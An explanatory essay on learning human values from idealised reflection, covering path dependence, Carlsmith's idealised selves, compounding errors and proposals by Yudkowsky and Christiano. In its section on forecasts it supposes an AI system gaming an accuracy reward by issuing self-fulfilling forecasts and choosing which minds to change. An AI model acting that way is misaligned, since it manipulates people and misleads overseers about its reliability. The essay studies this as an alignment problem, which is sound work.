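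A learner also can't fully predict the idealised people if they become better than it at everything. Anyone who could predict every move Stockfish makes could play as well as Stockfish. The learner may still predict some results, just as a beginner can predict that Stockfish will beat him without knowing which moves it will choose. It might be sure that wiser people would still object to torture, even if it didn't know what they would think of merging.

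### The same facts in a different order

Suppose Ruth has no opinion about merging. Over the next two weeks, she will meet a man who merged with his dying mother, and she will meet the man's aunt. The man is happy, but his aunt is angry that he remembers what she once told his mother in confidence. Ruth will hear the same two accounts whoever she meets first.

| | Ruth meets the son first | Ruth meets the aunt first |
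|---|---|---|
| After the first meeting | She thinks of merging as a way to mourn, like keeping a mother's letters | She thinks of merging as a way to read other people's letters |
| After the second meeting | She thinks the aunt should have had a say, which the law could require | She thinks the son is happy with something he had no right to take |
| Her verdict | Allow merging, if relatives can keep their secrets out of it | Forbid merging |

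The first meeting changes what Ruth thinks merging is, and she interprets the second meeting accordingly. Whichever meeting came first, she could explain why the Ruth who attended them in the other order had gone wrong. This is called *path dependence*, because her final view depends on how she reached it as well as on what she learned. If she were merely giving too much weight to whatever she heard last, she would probably want to correct the mistake once somebody pointed it out.

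Suppose meeting the son counts 4 points for merging and meeting the aunt counts 4 points against, but Ruth gives half weight to whatever conflicts with her first impression. Her total is 4 − 2 = 2 if she meets the son first and −4 + 2 = −2 if she meets the aunt first. More reflection won't necessarily bring the two totals together, because she may also give half weight to later conflicting evidence.

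With ten experiences instead of two, there are 3,628,800 possible orders. A superhuman learner might predict Ruth's verdict after every one and find that she would allow merging in 62% of them. Its prediction would be complete, but it still wouldn't have found the one verdict that Ruth would reach on reflection. To get a verdict from the 62%, somebody would have to choose an order or decide that a majority of orders is enough.

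It is uncertain how often this happens with real moral questions. The question-order effects psychologists have found might disappear after a year of thought. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests a reason to expect larger and more lasting effects. It argues that people's basic principles leave many of their moral views undetermined, and that their social surroundings, especially competition for status, determine much of what remains. No experiment has followed people through decades of careful reflection or had the same person go through it twice.

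### Doubts about the fully informed self

Philosophers raised similar problems before anyone applied them to AI. On a *full-information account*, a person's good is what she would want for her actual self if she knew everything relevant. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that this fully informed self might be impossible, or might have no special authority over the actual person.

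Sobel pointed out that to compare two lives fairly, the judge has to know what each is like from the inside. A judge who remembers life in a modern city can't know what life is like for an Amish woman who has never lived any other way. The judge could lose those memories before trying the Amish life and recover them later, but it isn't clear that recalling all the lives at once would give the judge a neutral point of view. Merging has the same difficulty. A son can only imagine knowing his mother's secrets before he merges, and afterward he can't recover what it was like not to know them.

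Rosati objected that people need different traits to appreciate different lives. A cautious person, for example, may never see what an adventurer sees in her own life. A judge who could appreciate every life might therefore be so unlike Ruth that it would be unclear why the judge's preferences should settle what is good for Ruth.

In an extreme example from *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself that he could become by learning more and thinking better. It has a brain the size of a galaxy, and its favourite world is full of tiny mirror-like machines bouncing light around in complicated patterns. It can't explain what is good about this world, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether this being has discovered something precious or has stopped sharing his values, and he isn't sure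 there is an answer.

To get an answer, someone would have to choose the right kind of reflection, and Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing it:

1. *Ignore what the person thinks about reflection.* We might give Ruth all the facts and nothing else. But facts don't tell her how to balance her sympathy for the son against a principle about privacy.
2. *Use the kind of reflection she favours now.* Ruth may favour several kinds that conflict. She might also trust calm deliberation until she learns that it would make her stop caring about her family, and then reasonably decide that she had trusted it too much.
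3. *Use the kind she would favour after reflection.* This is circular, because the answer depends on which kind of reflection she has already gone through. A process that brainwashed her could also leave her convinced that it was the best one.

Carlsmith concludes that no idealised version of a person has automatic authority over that person. He thinks that at some point people create their values by choosing, and that they do better to treat the wiser selves they imagine as advisers.

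Carlsmith's argument shows that full information might not settle what Ruth would endorse, but it doesn't show how often it would fail to. He accepts that many kinds of reflection might converge, and that some conclusions would be very rare even if they didn't. For example, he doubts that any plausible idealised version of himself would want to torture cats. A person whose values a system is trying to learn may therefore have a predictable considered view on some questions but not on others.

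### Small errors over a hundred steps

Flaws could compound, as Soares worries, because each step of reflection starts from the result of the one before. A learner would need to predict each step with 99.9% accuracy to have a 90% chance of getting a hundred in a row right.

That calculation treats any error as fatal, but reflection might also shrink errors. Suppose a learner predicts the percentage of people who would approve of merging after each step of reflection. Its error after step t + 1 is

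eₜ₊₁ = k × eₜ + 0.1

The learner starts with no error and adds 0.1 percentage points of error at each step of reflection. Each step also multiplies the existing error by k, so reflection partly corrects earlier errors if k is below 1 and magnifies them if k is above 1.

| Effect of each step on earlier errors | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10% (k = 0.9) | 0.7 points | 1 point |
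| Leaves them unchanged (k = 1) | 1 point | 10 points |
| Enlarges them by 2% (k = 1.02) | 1.1 points | 31 points |

The three cases look much the same after ten steps, so a test with people who have reflected for a month may not show what would happen after decades.

The value of k depends mostly on people. A slightly inaccurate model of Ruth is like a woman who differs slightly from Ruth. Reading and argument will make the model's forecast more accurate if they would bring the two women's opinions closer together, and less accurate if they would make small early differences grow. So Soares's worry and the reply that reflection corrects errors may both be right, but about different questions. Path dependence makes a considered verdict harder to define and errors in predicting it more likely to compound.

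Greater ability helps least where reflection magnifies errors. Suppose each step of reflection multiplies the existing error by 1.02 (k = 1.02). A better learner that adds only 0.01 points of new error per step, instead of 0.1, will still be off by 31 points after about 210 steps. Being ten times as accurate only about doubles the length of reflection it can predict. Where reflection shrinks errors, a mistake that recurs at every step can still matter. With k = 0.9, a learner that underestimates people's attachment to privacy by 2 points at each step will settle at an error of 20 points.

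Longer reflection does not necessarily correct errors. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one participant imagined someone locked in a box for life to decide whether to cure a man's cancer. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power could make life in the simulation pleasant, but that their values could change in other ways. For example, they would soon realise that they were hypothetical, and might then care more about hypothetical people. Others worried that early choices about the environment would have chaotic effects, or that the person would create an attractive companion and put off the work indefinitely.

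### Forecasts that change people's minds

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of what people will approve of can change the outcome. Suppose that in ten years 40% of people would approve of merging if a superhuman system kept its forecast to itself. If the system announces that f% will approve, some people treat this as advice, and (20 + 0.6f)% approve. Announcing 40% would therefore lead to 44% approval, making the forecast wrong, while announcing 50% would lead to 50% approval, making it right. A system rewarded for accuracy would learn to announce 50%, even though only 40% of people would have approved without an announcement.

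More than one forecast may also make itself true. If people tend to follow whichever side the system expects to win, approval might be 70% after a forecast above 50% and 30% after any other. Forecasts of 70% and 30% would then both be correct. The system could choose between them according to some other goal, and its record of correct forecasts would look the same.

Acting on a forecast has similar effects. A system that predicts people will accept merging might open a thousand clinics, and ten years later many of the survey's respondents would have merged. A more capable system makes this problem worse, because people have more reason to trust a system that is usually right, and one that predicts people well can identify which announcement or clinic would change the most minds.

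One remedy is to define the target as what people would endorse if the system stayed silent. Researchers could test this by sealing some forecasts and opening them years later, as long as the system didn't influence people in other ways. Christiano's simulated person is similarly protected, because the person reflects apart from the machine. But participants in the discussion pointed out that the person might try to predict how the machine would use their answer. If they expect the machine to handle only simple goals well, they may choose a simpler goal, so the machine's likely behaviour can influence the values it receives. One reply was that the simulation should take no input from the machine and shouldn't run a copy of it.

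Yudkowsky saw a related problem in his own proposal. The AI would predict people's future values to decide what to do, but its actions would be one of the main influences on that future. He was still looking for a way to stop the calculation from becoming an infinite loop.

Deciding which influences to exclude is also hard. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lets people consider more arguments only if the arguments aren't "hacking" their brains. One possible test, which Carlsmith discusses, is whether the same method could have persuaded someone of anything. A speaker who can make Ruth believe whatever he likes isn't giving her good reasons. But most people would have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and few consider that love the result of manipulation. Other dangerous messages might work only because of their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel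 with no false statements or errors of logic that turns its readers into egoists. An altruist told about this in advance may refuse to read it, while the people who have read it think she is missing something important.

### Acting without a settled answer

In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, simonskade points out that there may be many methods for working out what people would want if they were smarter, and that these may give different results. One response is to use several methods and act only where their results agree, first for each person and then across people. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a similar idea, in which an AI considers all the stable views humanity might reach on reflection and looks for what has the most coherent support among them.

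Suppose a learner simulates 1,000 ways that a country might reflect on merging. In 990 of them, people forbid merging with a mother who refused, and in 620 they allow it if she agreed. The learner has good reason to rule out the first practice, but not to promote the second. Yudkowsky wanted to require more agreement for making something happen than for preventing it. If our distant descendants had an 80% chance of treasuring cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he wouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with it, but he would probably stop them from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. He also didn't want a simple majority vote, because a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

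This approach is safer than a single extrapolation, but someone still has to decide which kinds of reflection to include. If a merging company controls the schools in several hundred of the 1,000 simulations, people may no longer agree about the mother who refused. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting rules might lead to different final ones, and he didn't mind as long as the result was a good place to live. People are also likely to agree least often in new situations, where they have the fewest shared judgements to build on.

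People could also do the reflecting themselves. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said he used to think an AI system had to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had come to think that a system which respected people's short-term preferences well enough would let them correct its course later. Such a system would have to predict that Ruth doesn't want anyone to deceive her or take away her choices, but it wouldn't have to predict what she would think of merging after a century.

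Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a program that answers questions by predicting what a person would say, except for a random 1% of questions, which the person answers instead. The program can't predict which questions these will be. This lets the person check and correct the program. But it only tests whether the program can predict the judgements the person makes when asked, and the person may not understand a plan that a superhuman system has invented.

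Yudkowsky considered a more limited check, in which a broad-minded person, the Last Judge, looks at the predicted future and answers only yes or no. The judge would reject a future in which everyone was dead or miserable. But he pointed out that an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be appalled by interracial marriage, and that a good future will probably contain something that would horrify people today. The judge would therefore have to distinguish moral progress from disaster without having done the reflection needed to tell them apart.

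Leaving the reflection to people doesn't remove path dependence or manipulation either. Their conclusions can still depend on whether they meet the son or the aunt first, and companies and AI systems will still try to persuade them. But it lets them notice a change they dislike and argue about it, as long as the systems around them don't prevent this and nobody has already done something irreversible.

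For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted an AI to leave options open when people's future wishes were unpredictable, and to stop or ask its programmers when those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. This works well for decisions that can wait. A country could postpone a law on merging for ten years and learn from a small trial, but a woman with a month to live can't wait for the results. If the clinic refuses to scan her brain, her son loses the choice for good. The clinic could scan her memories and store them until he and the country decide, but it would then be keeping her sister's secrets without having asked the sister.
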